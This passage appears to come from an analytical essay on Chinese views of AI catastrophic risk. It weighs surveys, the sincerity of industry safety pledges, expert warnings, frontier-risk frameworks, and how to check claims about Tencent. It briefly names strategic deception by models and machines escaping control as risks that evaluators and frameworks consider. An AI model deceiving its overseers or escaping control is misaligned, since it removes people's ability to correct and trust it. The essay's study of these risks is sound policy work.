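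Corvino and Li's survey is the most informative about catastrophic risk. Students at two elite universities ranked AI last among several possible threats to humanity's existence, although half agreed that it would eventually be more intelligent than people. Among AI's own dangers, they worried most about surveillance, followed by misinformation and existential risk. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, so fear of giving the wrong answer evidently didn't determine the results. But the students' views may differ from those of the engineers and managers already working at AI companies.

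The Jamestown Foundation compares Zeng's result on the pause with American polls, in which 51 to 61 percent supported one. The gap is large, but the American polls used different wording and different kinds of samples. In an online discussion of *Survey*, a co-author said the team had translated many questions from Western surveys to allow direct comparison, and acknowledged that there was much less data from China.

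Small changes in what a survey asks can make the same public look cautious or relaxed. TIME (2023) reported that 91 percent of respondents in one of Zeng's surveys supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. Supporting a framework is easy when the question mentions no drawback, whereas a pause has an obvious one. Zeng is also a prominent participant in the debate he was measuring. A month before the questionnaire on the pause, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) introduced another survey on whether humanity should build strong AI at all.

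### Are Chinese safety commitments sincere?

The AI Industry Alliance's December 2024 pledge started much of this argument. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and American developers. Colville replied that the companies already knew about the internet regulator's draft standards, so their promise to red-team models might refer mainly to political tests. Both sides quote the same words, so the text of the pledge can't settle which reading is right.

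Warnings that Chinese experts give to domestic audiences are stronger evidence of concern. MIRI quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council that people hadn't given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect humankind. A sceptic could dismiss that as diplomacy. It is harder to dismiss two articles that Gao Wen wrote in late 2023 for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, in which he said that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". An engineer who worked for a committee of the Central Military Commission also wrote that loss of control could be an existential risk. Zhou and colleagues report both cases. (Gao runs a state-backed laboratory and might benefit from a safety programme, but he could have asked for money without mentioning extinction.)

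Chinese institutions have also taken some action at home. China's natural science foundation offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000) for research on six topics in large models, two of which concerned alignment or safety evaluation. The grant was tiny by the standards of AI spending, but it was probably not meant to impress a foreign audience. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception.

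Sceptics point to the state's own stated aims. In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville notes that the government's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the technology's benefits. He also quotes an official commentary saying that a new national safety framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) goes further, arguing that Chinese diplomats leave "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide the term's authoritarian meaning at home, and that China's rules are a tool of political control.

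The companies' record gives the sceptics more evidence. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by autumn 2025, and that DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the Chinese pledge in July 2025. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the documentation for the company's v3.2 model. Transformer conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them.

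The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Colville accepts that some Chinese scientists seem genuinely motivated by safety. AI Frontiers, which is more hopeful, says that frontier safety comes second to economic growth in China and that CnAISDA has no staff or budget of its own. It adds that compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy worldwide, not just in China. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much influence worried scientists have over companies and the Party.

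Remler's claim is too strong. He is right that China's framework counts "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk, but the same series of documents also covers biological weapons and machines that escape control.

Institutions can also care about both their reputation and safety. A better test of sincerity is what they do when safety conflicts with something else they want. Colville suggests open-weight release as such a case, since it is national strategy and makes misuse harder to prevent. He thought reversing that strategy was impossible. Events in 2026 partly support him. For the sake of safety, Z.ai accepted a delay and Moonshot accepted a model that was weaker at hacking, but both companies kept publishing weights.

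### How to check a claim such as "Tencent is worried about AGI"

1. **Find the Chinese original.** See whether it uses 通用人工智能 (AGI), 超级智能 (superintelligence) or only *anquan*, and how much of the text is about the danger. Cao Jianfeng's 2024 chapter for TRI gives it one clause.
2. **Identify the author.** TRI's researchers disagree about value alignment, so a quotation from any of them needs a name attached.
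3. **Establish the text's status in the company.** Jason Si's advice to the government carries more weight than a researcher's essay, because he is also a Tencent vice-president. Even that was a signed article, not a company policy. A guest essay carries less weight still.
4. **Look for matching conduct.** AI Frontiers lists Tencent among the companies that signed the December 2024 pledge, but a voluntary promise costs little. A published level of risk at which Tencent would withhold a model would be much better evidence. A department's name is not enough, as TechNode's account of ByteDance's data and safety unit showed.

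These checks leave a much narrower claim about Tencent. In 2024, a researcher at its policy institute mentioned loss of control and recommended value alignment, while the institute's dean advised the government not to exaggerate future risks.
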